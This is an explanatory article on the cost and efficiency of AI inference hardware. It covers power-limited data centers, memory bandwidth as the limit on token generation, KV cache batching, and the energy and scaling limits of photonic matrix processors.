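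New chips may be hard to make cheaply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside a GPU, accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The maker of a photonic processor that used the same memory would still pay most of those costs. A new chipmaker could, however, lower the purchase price by accepting a smaller profit margin than NVIDIA does, even if its hardware were no cheaper to make.

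### When power is the limit

The calculation so far assumes that an operator can buy as much power as it wants at 8.34 cents. If it can't, an efficient chip is worth far more than the electricity it saves. A site with a fixed supply of power can sell only as many tokens as that power can produce, so doubling the tokens per megawatt doubles what it can sell. This is the best argument for energy-efficient hardware, and many people in the industry accept its premise that power is limited. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when asked what would do most to increase the supply of computing.

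A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

yearly profit = tokens sold × (price per token − server cost per token) − cost of the site

The site's building, grid connection, energy and staff cost about $2.7 billion a year in Epoch's model. This cost stays the same whichever chips are installed, because the site uses all the power it can get. Servers and networking cost about $5.8 billion, and that figure grows with the number of tokens, because a chip that uses less power still has to be bought.

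The table bases its price on what a company earns by renting out its chips. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts that at $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, so the table uses $11 billion a year for the output of one gigawatt of today's GPUs. It also assumes that the new chips cost the same per token as GPUs.

| One-gigawatt site, billion dollars a year | Today's GPUs | Twice the tokens per megawatt | Ten times |
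|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 5.8 | 11.6 | 58 |
| Site, energy, staff | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Total cost | 8.5 | 14.3 | 60.7 |
| Revenue if prices hold | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| Profit | 2.5 | 7.7 | 49.3 |
| Cost of today's yearly output | 8.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 |

Doubling efficiency raises profit by $5.2 billion a year. The electricity saved on the original output is worth $0.3 billion, so counting only that saving understates the chip's value to this operator about 17-fold.

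The cost per token falls much less, by 16% with the chip that doubles output and by 29% with the chip that multiplies it by ten. The cost can never fall by more than about a third, because each additional token needs its share of a server. Ten times the output also requires about $240 billion of servers and networking for a single site, instead of $24 billion.

Efficiency on this scale could therefore greatly raise an operator's profits without making tokens much cheaper to produce. The chip's maker would probably take part of the gain. An operator in this position would break even on the doubly efficient chip at a price 45% above that of GPUs, and at a higher price if computing were scarcer. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that large blocks of computing available at short notice rent for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. At that rent, the operator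 would break even on the same chip at nearly five times the price of a GPU.

Customers would benefit when the additional tokens drove prices down. If a power shortage keeps the price of a gigawatt's output at $11 billion, and efficient chips end the shortage, competition could push the price toward the $6.1 billion it costs to produce. That fall of about 45% is much larger than the energy saving alone, but it could happen only once. Ending the shortage would also take a great many chips, because demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, by Epoch's rough estimate.

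### How scarce power is

In 2026 there is strong evidence of a shortage in the United States. Arshad (2026) reports in *A 'mismatch in timing'* that, according to the insurance broker Howden, the power supplied to data centers has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% a year. An executive at Marsh, another insurance firm, expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss their developers' one- to two-year schedules. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the sites.

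*US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States adds only about 15 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity a year for all uses, while new data centers alone need 21 gigawatts in 2026, and that the grid's spare capacity will be gone by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of its target in its capacity auction for 2027–28. Gas turbines and the large transformers that go with them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months historically.

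Politics has added to the delays. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity face new risk after the elections. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that even projects backed by large technology companies are struggling with shortages of skilled workers and equipment.

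Some of these figures exaggerate the problem, because lists of projects waiting for a grid connection include speculative and duplicate requests (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). In mid-2024, the Ohio utility AEP had 35 gigawatts of requests, and 68% came from developers who did not yet control any land.

Operators can also avoid relying on the grid by buying their own generators. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Generator prices support this. Pandey and colleagues put gas turbines and engines at roughly $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt. Supplying Epoch's site, including its 14% overhead, would take about $2 billion of equipment. That comes to about $0.3 billion a year before fuel and spare units, or around 3% of the site's yearly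 cost. On-site power often costs much more than grid power, but even doubling Epoch's electricity price would add only 7% to the cost of a token.

Many companies have already chosen on-site power. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of it during 2026, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), and Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Operators may also be able to get more power from the existing grid. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could free up 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at times of peak demand. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

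An efficient chip therefore commands its large premium only while operators are waiting for turbines, permits and grid connections. Once those arrive, the value of saving a megawatt falls back to roughly what it costs to supply one. The waits last several years and could well continue into the 2030s if demand keeps growing, so the premium may last long enough to matter for a new chip.

The supply of silicon may also limit AI data centers more than power does. RenewEconomy argues that this will be the case through 2027, because memory is in chronically short supply and the leading factories can't make enough chips. An operator with spare power but too few chips gains little from a chip that saves power. A new design could help only if it didn't depend on the same factories and memory.

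### How long the equipment lasts

The cost of a token depends far more on how long the equipment lasts than on the price of electricity. Epoch AI calculates that the $8.5 billion yearly cost would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven. With output unchanged, a token would cost about 53% more in the first case and 18% less in the second. The $4.5 billion increase in the first case is more than seven times the yearly energy bill.

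A shorter lifespan can make a new chip more expensive to use than a GPU. Suppose a chip uses a tenth of the energy, allows a smaller building and has the same purchase price as a GPU for the same token throughput. It saves $2 billion a year if it lasts as long as a GPU. If it lasts only three years, the yearly cost comes to about $11 billion and its tokens cost 29% more than a GPU's. It would then have to sell for about a quarter less than the GPU to match the GPU's cost per token.

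Operators usually retire AI chips before they break, when newer chips use the same space and power so much better that replacement is profitable. The energy efficiency of conventional AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, GPUs would close a tenfold efficiency gap in about seven years. If a new chip with a tenfold lead took four years to get from a laboratory demonstration to large-scale production, its lead would shrink to about 2.6-fold by the time it went on sale.

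GPUs have so far lost value slowly, and the H100 rented for more in 2026 than a year earlier. A new kind of chip has no such record, so investors may demand a higher return for the risk. If they demand 15% instead of 6.5%, the recovery factor for a five-year life rises from 0.24 to about 0.30. On Epoch's $24 billion of servers and networking, that adds $1.4 billion to the annual cost, more than twice what the site spends on electricity.

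Low energy use could, on the other hand, help a chip stay in service. Once an operator has bought a chip, it is worth running as long as its tokens bring in more than the electricity and upkeep cost. A chip with a small power bill can therefore stay profitable to run at token prices that would make an operator shut down a GPU, and a site short of power would also replace it among the last. If the new chip lasted seven years, its yearly cost would be about $5 billion, and its tokens would be 41% cheaper than those of a GPU with the life Epoch assumes.

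## Why memory, more than arithmetic, limits token generation

Photonic processors may multiply faster or more efficiently, but a GPU spends much of its time during decode waiting for memory. How much a better multiplier would help depends on how a chip's arithmetic speed compares with its memory bandwidth.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate how fast a chip can run a task with a rule called the roofline model:

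speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of multiplications and additions a chip performs on each byte it fetches from memory. The chip reaches its peak speed only when this number is high enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Otherwise, memory limits its speed.

NVIDIA's H200 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 4.8 terabytes a second from memory. It therefore needs to perform about 206 operations for each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*). Decode for a single user requires about one operation per byte. Storing the model's weights at 4 bits raises that to four, because each byte then holds two weights and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition.

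Suppose an H200 runs Llama 3 70B at 4 bits per weight for one user. The 70 billion weights fill 35 gigabytes, and the chip needs 7.3 milliseconds to read them from memory for each token. The 140 billion arithmetic operations per token take 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed. A multiplier a hundred times faster would shorten the time per token by 2% at most. Most chips fetch the next weights while they multiply the current ones, and on those chips the gain would be zero.

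This gives a simple ceiling for one user:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ model size

For the H200, the ceiling is 4,800 GB/s ÷ 35 GB, or about 137 tokens a second. Doubling the bandwidth would double it. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the part used for each token counts toward the size. Splitting a model across several GPUs also raises the ceiling, because they all read their shares at the same time. Speculative decoding can raise it too, since one pass may yield several tokens. Erdil puts that gain at up to twofold.

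Real systems generate tokens well below the speed that memory bandwidth allows. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, describe a server with eight Blackwell GPUs that can read 64 terabytes a second. GLM-5 at 8 bits must read 42 gigabytes per token, so the server could in theory generate about 1,500 tokens a second for one user. The serving software TileRT reached 500. The gap comes mostly from delays, because a GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs and each one takes time to start. Faster multipliers would not shorten these delays. Better software can close part of the gap, but it can't raise the limit set by memory bandwidth.

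Ma and colleagues came close to a direct test of how much arithmetic speed matters. They slowed the computing cores of an H200 GPU from 1,980 to 780 megahertz and left the memory at full speed. With models of about 4 billion weights and answers of about 1,000 tokens, output speed usually fell by around 1%, and by 4% at most. Raising the clock above 1,590 megahertz increased power draw by 9% but barely increased speed. Their software left the GPU idle more than half the time, and the slower cores used some of that idle time, so the result does not isolate the effect of memory. With answers of 16,000 tokens and 16 or more users, some models did lose speed at low clocks.

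The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The price of high-bandwidth memory also rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth.

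### What batching can share

Batching lets many users share each reading of the weights, but they can't share a KV cache. Each user has a different conversation, so each user's cache is useful only for that user's next token. The time for one pass is therefore:

time per pass = (weights + users × KV cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The size of the cache depends on the model's design and the length of the conversation. For each token, every one of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers stores a key and a value, each made up of 8 groups of 128 numbers, according to the online guide How To Scale Your Model. At two bytes per number, that is 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 131,072 tokens takes 42.9 gigabytes, more than the model's weights take at 4 bits each.

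The table applies the formula to the H200 and ignores delays.

| Users and length of each conversation | Gigabytes read per pass | Milliseconds per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, 4,096 tokens | 36.3 | 7.6 | 132 | 132 |
| 8 users, 4,096 tokens | 45.7 | 9.5 | 105 | 840 |
| 32 users, 4,096 tokens | 77.9 | 16.2 | 62 | 1,970 |
| 1 user, 131,072 tokens | 77.9 | 16.2 | 62 | 62 |

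Serving 32 users instead of one raises total output 15-fold but cuts each user's speed by about half. Ma and colleagues measured a more than 20-fold drop in energy per token when the batch grew from 1 to 32. But a single user with a very long conversation makes the chip read as much data per pass as 32 users with short ones, and each pass produces one token instead of 32.

Batching also raises the number of operations the chip performs per byte of weights. With 4-bit weights, each extra user adds four, so the H200 reaches its break-even point of 206 operations per byte at about 52 users. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the part of the pass that uses the weights, and a faster multiplier starts to help. Batching does not raise the operations per byte of KV cache, because users cannot share it. *AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) puts that figure at 32 for Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model,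 with its cache at 8 bits. NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU can perform 795 operations per byte, so this part of decode uses about 4% of its arithmetic capacity. The two computing dies that provide that capacity take up 67% of the package area.

Software can shrink the cache. Patel and Singh report that the method in DeepSeek's recent models cuts it roughly tenfold compared with the original design of these models. A simpler method already cuts Llama 3 70B's cache eightfold, so that model would gain much less from DeepSeek's method.

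### Where the energy goes

Reading memory also uses far more energy than arithmetic. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements for the A100, NVIDIA's main data-center GPU of 2020. One 16-bit arithmetic operation takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one byte takes 12.7 picojoules if it comes from the small memory inside each core, 37.7 if it comes from the larger cache that the whole chip shares, and 105 if it comes from memory outside the chip. About two-thirds of the 105 is used to move the data across the GPU itself.

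For the H100 of 2022, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per arithmetic operation and 93 picojoules per byte read from memory outside the chip. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 360 operations. Patel and Singh quote figures for 45-nanometer chips from around 2008, which come to between 160 and 325 picojoules per byte. Arguments for new hardware that rest on these older figures overstate the energy a read takes today roughly two- to threefold.

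The H100 figures give a rough split for the 70-billion-weight example, with conversations of 4,096 tokens.

| Joules per token | 1 user | 32 users |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 3.27 | 0.10 |
| Reading the KV cache | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Arithmetic's share | 2% | 24% |

This leaves out the power a chip draws when idle and the energy used by its internal caches and control circuits, which would lower arithmetic's share. Wasted arithmetic raises that share, because a GPU's matrix units work on fixed-size blocks and fill the empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that with small batches this waste reached 20.5% of the energy an A100 spent on its work.

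Yu and colleagues measured an H100 while it ran the attention part of a large Qwen3 model, which rereads the KV cache, for one user with a long conversation. The chip drew 693 watts, almost its maximum, but used only about 5% of its arithmetic capacity. Memory took under 200 watts, the shared cache 130, and static power, which the chip draws whatever it is doing, 125. The remaining 240 watts or so went mostly to moving data around the chip and to control circuits. At 0.52 picojoules per operation, arithmetic at 5% of the chip's peak would use about 26 watts, or 4% of the total. This is an extreme case, since it covers only attention, but long conversations are becoming common. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured whole models in *RPU* and found that memory reads alone take 30% to 50% of the energy when batches are small.

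Vartziotis and colleagues instead estimate that arithmetic takes the largest share of the energy for a request with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, and that reading the weights takes almost none. But they count six operations per weight for each token, rather than the usual two. They also assume that only about a tenth of the weights move from memory for each token, a fraction they fitted to measurements of total energy. Their totals are within 5% to 27% of the measured ones, but this doesn't confirm how they divide the energy between arithmetic and memory. Their estimate probably fits a busy server, where many users share each reading of the weights, better than a server with one user.

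### How much a better multiplier can save

The total saving from improving one part of a system depends on how large that part is. Suppose arithmetic takes a fraction f of the energy, and everything else takes 1 − f. A multiplier k times more efficient cuts the arithmetic to f ÷ k and leaves the rest as it was. The overall gain is the old total divided by the new one:

gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

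Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, the part of a system that isn't improved limits the overall gain. If arithmetic takes 30% of the energy and a new unit does it 100 times more efficiently, overall efficiency improves by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.003), or about 1.42. Even if arithmetic used no energy, the factor would be only 1.43, because the other 70% would remain.

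| Arithmetic's share of the energy | Gain if arithmetic is 10 times more efficient | 100 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (attention over a long conversation) | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% (a cautious figure for prefill) | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 70% (an optimistic figure for prefill) | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |

A laboratory result for a multiplier alone is a poor guide to the energy used per token. If multiplication accounts for 30% of that energy, making the multiplier 100 times more efficient instead of 10 times increases the overall gain by about 4%.

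The saving shrinks further outside the chip. GPUs use a little over 60% of a server's energy, according to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), so a 1.4-fold efficiency gain inside the GPU becomes about 1.2-fold for the whole server. Energy is about 7% of what a data center spends on a token, so that gain would cut the cost by roughly 1%. A new multiplier can also use energy in ways that a GPU doesn't. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) estimates that converters and receiver amplifiers would use 67% of the energy in its optical unit design.

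The case for a new multiplier is much stronger in prefill than in decode. Adiletta and colleagues found that an H100 draws 90% of its rated power in prefill and 34% in decode. When its arithmetic units are kept busy, the whole chip uses about 1 picojoule per operation, and the operation itself uses about 0.52 of that, which gives the 50% in the table. The table's 70% comes from assuming the chip could run at peak speed on its rated 700 watts, in which case arithmetic would use just over 70% of the power.

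Faster arithmetic would also speed up prefill, which matters more than saving energy because the hardware costs more than the electricity. When the H200 reads the 800-token letter from the earlier example, it performs about 3,200 operations for each byte of 4-bit weights, far above its break-even point of 206. The arithmetic takes about 113 milliseconds, and reading the weights takes 7. A faster multiplier could shorten prefill about 15-fold before memory became the limit. Many operators already run prefill and decode on separate machines, so they could use a chip that did only prefill.

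The amount of prefill work that remains is less certain. Software agents send long prompts, but most of each prompt repeats text the model has already processed. SemiAnalysis is building a benchmark from recorded coding sessions, in which the median prompt has 140,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues report that a server could in theory reuse a median of 99.2% of a prompt from its cache. That would leave about 1,100 tokens to process in a typical prompt, but each decode pass would still have to read the cache for all 140,000.

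Faster arithmetic can also help decode indirectly, by allowing larger batches. Karfakis and colleagues modeled DeepSeek-V3 on 144 A100s, with each user receiving at least 15 tokens a second. Doubling either the arithmetic speed or the memory bandwidth saved at most 6% of the energy if the operator changed nothing else. When the operator could also change the batch size and how the model was split, doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling the bandwidth saved 26%. With faster arithmetic, larger batches spread the memory reads and static power over more users. So arithmetic still matters at slow speeds and large batches. The result may not carry over to newer chips, because the H100 has nearly twice as much arithmetic per byte of bandwidth as the A100, according to the specifications in *The xPU-athalon* by Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026).

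### Bringing memory closer to the arithmetic

Putting memory closer to the arithmetic is one way past the memory limit, and makers of conventional chips are already doing it. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it and about 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. Groq's much smaller chips each have 0.23 gigabytes of memory, all on the chip.

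Golden and colleagues measured the time per token for Llama 3.1 8B with small batches. Cerebras took 22.9% as long as an H100, and Groq took 30%. They tested the Cerebras machine directly and Groq through its online service. Cerebras has 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but was only about 4.4 times as fast. Once memory stops being the limit, other factors, such as communication and software, limit speed.

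On-chip memory also takes a lot of silicon. A 70-billion-weight model needs four Cerebras wafers or hundreds of Groq chips, according to Adiletta and colleagues. Cerebras' machine draws 80% of its rated power when idle, compared with 20% for a GPU, so it has to stay busy to be efficient. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew on-chip memory and that Cerebras and Groq later had to add external memory.

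Another approach puts small processors inside the memory chips or right next to them. Ma and Patterson estimate that processing inside the memory chip gives 5 to 10 times the standard bandwidth per watt, and processing on a separate chip nearby gives 2 to 5 times. They still prefer the nearby version for data centers, because processors inside the memory chip require software to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data, while nearby processors can handle pieces of 16 to 32 gigabytes. Yu and colleagues propose replacing the GPU's computing dies with more memory stacks, each with its own processor underneath. In their simulations, attention runs 15.5 times faster than on an H100 and uses 6.9 times less energy.

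Memory can also sit directly on top of the processor. *Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a chip with memory dies standing on edge above the computing cores, with gaps for liquid cooling. The modeled chip has three times the bandwidth of a similar chip with memory at its side. For models of 8 to 70 billion weights, it produces 2.1 to 2.4 times as many tokens in decode at the same speed per user. The design needs finer electrical contacts than manufacturers have demonstrated. With today's contacts, it would have less than a third of the conventional chip's bandwidth.

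Karfakis and colleagues used their model to separate the effects of memory and arithmetic. They modeled a chip the size of an A100 with memory stacked on it, limited it to 250 watts instead of 400, and kept the A100's arithmetic technology. Decode output rose 1.85-fold. When they also made the arithmetic twice as fast and halved its energy, the gain rose only to 2.06-fold.

These stacked and near-memory designs have only been simulated, so they are no closer to market than many photonic chips. But they build on parts the industry already makes. Memory makers are moving the bottom layer of their newest stacks to advanced manufacturing processes, which leaves room for processors there.

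### Keeping the weights in the computing device

Another way around the memory limit is to store the weights permanently in the device that does the multiplying, so the chip never fetches them. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Reading them from the kind of memory used in phones takes about 2.24 joules per token, however efficient the arithmetic is. Neuromorphic chips that store weights beside their neurons avoid this energy use, and so would a photonic processor with enough optical components to hold a whole model. A photonic processor that has to reload its weights from ordinary memory for every token has the same bandwidth limit as a GPU.

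The KV cache limits this approach, because it grows with every token and no device can hold it permanently. In the H200 example, removing the weight reads would cut the data per pass from 36.3 to 1.3 gigabytes for one user with a short conversation, allowing a 27-fold speedup. With 32 such users, or one user with 131,072 tokens, the data would fall only from 77.9 to 42.9 gigabytes, allowing a 1.8-fold speedup. Fixed weights help most when batches are small and conversations are short, and would help a busy data center much less.

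## Chips that multiply with light

Light crosses a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, and splitting a beam or adding several together takes almost no energy. In a photonic processor, converting the numbers into light and back uses far more energy than the multiplication itself, so whether the chip saves energy depends on how many multiplications it performs per conversion.

### One multiplication, step by step

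In the small multiplication from the first section, the inputs 2, 0 and 1 meet the weights 0.5, 4 and 3, and the answer is 4. A simple photonic processor does it in five steps:

1. Electronics read the inputs from memory, and a digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each one into a voltage.
2. Each voltage drives a modulator, which sets the brightness of a laser beam. The beams leave with two units of light, none, and one unit.
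3. Each beam passes through an element that transmits a fixed fraction of its light. No element can transmit more than 100%, so the processor divides the weights by the largest, 4, and sets the elements to 12.5%, 100% and 75%. The beams come out with 0.25, 0 and 0.75 units.
4. One detector catches all three beams and produces a current proportional to the total, 1 unit. This step does the addition.
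5. An amplifier strengthens the current, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures it, and the electronics multiply the reading by 4 to undo the scaling. The answer is 4.

Light intensity can't be negative, so representing negative numbers takes an extra step. Many designs use two detectors and subtract one reading from the other.

For the next row of weights, the chip splits the same beams and sends a copy through another row of elements to another detector, so it doesn't have to convert the inputs again. A 256 × 256 array therefore does 65,536 multiplications with 256 input conversions and 256 output conversions.

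### The main designs

Designs differ mainly in what they use as the weighted elements.

An interferometer mesh is a grid of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. Each one splits a beam into two paths, delays one slightly and recombines them, and the delay sets how much light leaves through each exit. A mesh can be programmed to multiply by almost any matrix, but the light weakens at every stage. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, use a loss of 0.23 decibels per stage. At that rate, about 3% of the light gets through a mesh 64 inputs wide, and about one part in 800,000 through a mesh 256 inputs wide.

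A microring is a tiny loop of waveguide that responds to one color of light. Each input travels on its own color, and tuning a ring sets how much of that color reaches the detector. Rings take up little space, but only a limited number of colors fit within their range. Each color needs a band about ten times as wide as its signal rate, so rings with a typical one-terahertz range can handle about 100 inputs at a billion samples a second and only 10 at ten billion.

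A crossbar splits the light from each input evenly among all the outputs and dims each copy by the right amount. This wastes most of the light. In a 100 × 100 crossbar, one ten-thousandth of an input's light reaches any given output.

Free-space optics sends light through open space instead of waveguides. A display shows the inputs as pixels, and its light passes through a panel whose pixels hold the weights. One panel can hold millions of weights, but the system is harder to mass-produce than a chip.

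Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, from IBM and two German universities, simulated the three chip designs, including their converters and amplifiers. The table gives efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). One TOPS/W equals one picojoule per operation.

| Design | Matrix size | TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|
| Microrings (simulated) | up to 100 × 100 | at most 15 |
| Interferometer mesh (simulated) | up to 800 × 800 | at most 10 |
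| Crossbar (simulated) | up to 100 × 100 | at most 0.4 |
| IBM's Hermes (built, electronic) | 256 × 256 | 9.76 |
| Lightmatter's processor (built, photonic) | 128 × 128 | 0.81 |

Hermes is also an analog chip, but it adds electric currents instead of light. IBM has an interest in the comparison, but the best simulated photonic design is still only about 1.5 times as efficient as an existing electronic chip.

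The built photonic processor in the table, from the American company Lightmatter, uses light only to broadcast the inputs across the array, and electronics do the weighting and adding.

### Why the optical step gets cheaper as the matrix grows

An array with N inputs and N outputs performs N × N multiplications but only N conversions in each direction. The energy of each multiplication is therefore:

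energy per multiplication = (input conversion + output conversion + light per output) ÷ N + energy to hold one weight

Each product needs less light when a photonic chip sums more products into one output, because the detector's error depends on the total light that arrives, however many beams it came from. Light arrives as separate photons, and a detector that should catch 10,000 of them will typically be off by about 100, the square root. For the same precision, an output that sums 10,000 products needs no more light than one that sums 100, so each product can use a hundredth as much.

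Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied this argument to language models in *Optical Transformers*. They built a test bench from the screen of a 2016 Google Pixel phone, a liquid-crystal panel and a camera, then used it to run about 10,000 single-row multiplications from a small model similar to GPT-2, one at a time. They averaged repeated runs to remove random noise and added the remaining errors to a simulation of the whole model, which predicted text nearly as well as the digital version.

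Their energy estimate is for a much larger machine that nobody has built. Its main inputs are:

- 12.4 picojoules to bring in a number: 2.4 to read it from on-chip memory and 10 for a 5-bit DAC.
- About 8 picojoules to take one out: 2.4 for the amplifier, 3.2 for a 7-bit ADC and 2.4 to write the result.
- About 0.05 picojoules of light per output.
- Almost nothing to hold a weight in place.

Together these come to about 20.4 picojoules per input–output pair. The table shows this figure divided by the array's width, alongside the 0.3 picojoules per multiplication and addition that Anderson and colleagues assume for NVIDIA's A100.

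| Width of the array | Picojoules per multiplication | Compared with the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.3 | 7.5 times worse |
| 64 | 0.32 | about equal |
| 256 | 0.080 | 3.8 times better |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 15 times better |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | about 150 times better |

Anderson and colleagues conclude that optical hardware could have an energy advantage of more than 100 times on models with about 500 billion weights. For a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion weights, they estimate an advantage of more than 8,000 times.

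The 100-fold figure requires a 10,000 × 10,000 array that completes a multiplication every tenth of a nanosecond. The estimate also assumes that the weights never have to be reloaded, that photon noise is the only limit on how dim the light can be, and that larger models need no more output precision than smaller ones. The paper's simulations support the last assumption for models that represent each token with up to 1,536 numbers. The paper acknowledges that existing prototypes are either much slower or much smaller than the machine it describes.

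### What the ideal leaves out

**Converters.** *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a study of a photonic chip for image recognition, found that analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) used more energy than any other part when the chip ran its smallest model. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles an ADC's energy, so the 3.2 picojoules used at 7 bits become about 25 at 10 bits. Longer sums need more bits because they cover a wider range of values, and an ADC with too few bits loses the fine detail. In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, founder Nick Harris describes amplifying the analog signal before the ADC reads it, which recovers some of that detail but risks clipping the largest values.

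*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor with an average error of 19.4% on a single pass. Averaging four passes to reduce noise cut the error to 10.9% and the speed to a quarter. More averaging lowered the error to about 3% but no further, mostly because the chip could not set its weights exactly. Language models tolerate low precision, often around 4 bits, so errors of a few percent may be acceptable.

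A laser wastes most of its electricity. Bhatta and Thakkar (2026), in *Green Light*, assume that 10% of it becomes light, and about 8% of that light remains after their main optical losses. Applying both figures to Anderson and colleagues' estimate raises the energy used for light from 0.05 to 5.7 picojoules per output and the total from 20.4 to 26, but the argument still holds.

The amount of light a detector needs is a bigger problem. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that the signal must rise well above the amplifier's electronic noise, which is a stricter requirement than overcoming photon noise alone. On their assumptions, the laser power per multiplication falls only with the square root of N for microrings and rises with the square root of N for crossbars, so bigger crossbars are less efficient.

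Many of the elements that hold the weights use a small heater to keep their setting. A heater that draws 2 milliwatts, the figure Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use for a microring, adds 2 picojoules to every multiplication at a billion operations a second. That is more than six times the A100 figure, and a bigger array does not reduce it. Phase-change materials hold a setting without power, but they switch slowly and wear out, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

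Heat changes how optical components behave, especially microrings. Lightmatter had to stabilize each of about a million photonic elements with its own control circuits.

Between matrix multiplications, a language model applies simple nonlinear functions, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Today's photonic designs compute these functions electronically, so each layer's results must be converted to digital form and then back into light.

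In attention, the model compares each new token with its record of the earlier ones by multiplying two sets of numbers. Both sets come from the user's conversation, so the chip has to load both instead of leaving fixed weights in the array, which removes much of the advantage of size. Anderson and colleagues found that attention used a lot of energy for little computation. They expected its share of the energy to be small in the largest models, but they assumed sequences of about 2,000 tokens. The median prompt in the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded had 140,000 tokens.

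### Fitting a large model into a small array

Real arrays are far smaller than real models, so a photonic processor has to cut each matrix into tiles and load them one after another. A 256 × 256 array holds 65,536 weights. To use every weight of a trillion-weight model once, it needs:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 15.3 million loads

A mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its weights per token would still need 1.5 million.

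At one byte per weight, the H200's memory could deliver a tile in about 14 nanoseconds. The array would need about one nanosecond to use that tile for one token, so it would be idle more than 90% of the time. All 15.3 million loads would take 0.21 seconds, the same time the H200 needs to read the weights.

Loading also uses most of the energy. Reading a byte takes 93 picojoules, as on the H100, and setting the weight with a DAC takes another 10, so each weight takes 103 picojoules to load and 0.08 to use. The processor can make up for this only by passing many tokens through each tile before replacing it. The next table compares this with a GPU that uses the same 93 picojoules to read each weight and 0.3 for each multiplication.

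| Tokens that use each load | GPU, picojoules per multiplication | 256 × 256 photonic array | Photonic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 103.1 | 0.9 × |
| 32 | 3.21 | 3.30 | 1.0 × |
| 800 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 2.0 × |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 3.4 × |

The comparison is rough, since it combines figures from two GPU generations and leaves out lasers, heaters and the KV cache. Like any faster multiplier, a photonic processor suits prefill better than decode. It uses half the GPU's energy to read the 800-token prompt, but in decode it breaks even at about 45 users and needs hundreds for a clear gain.

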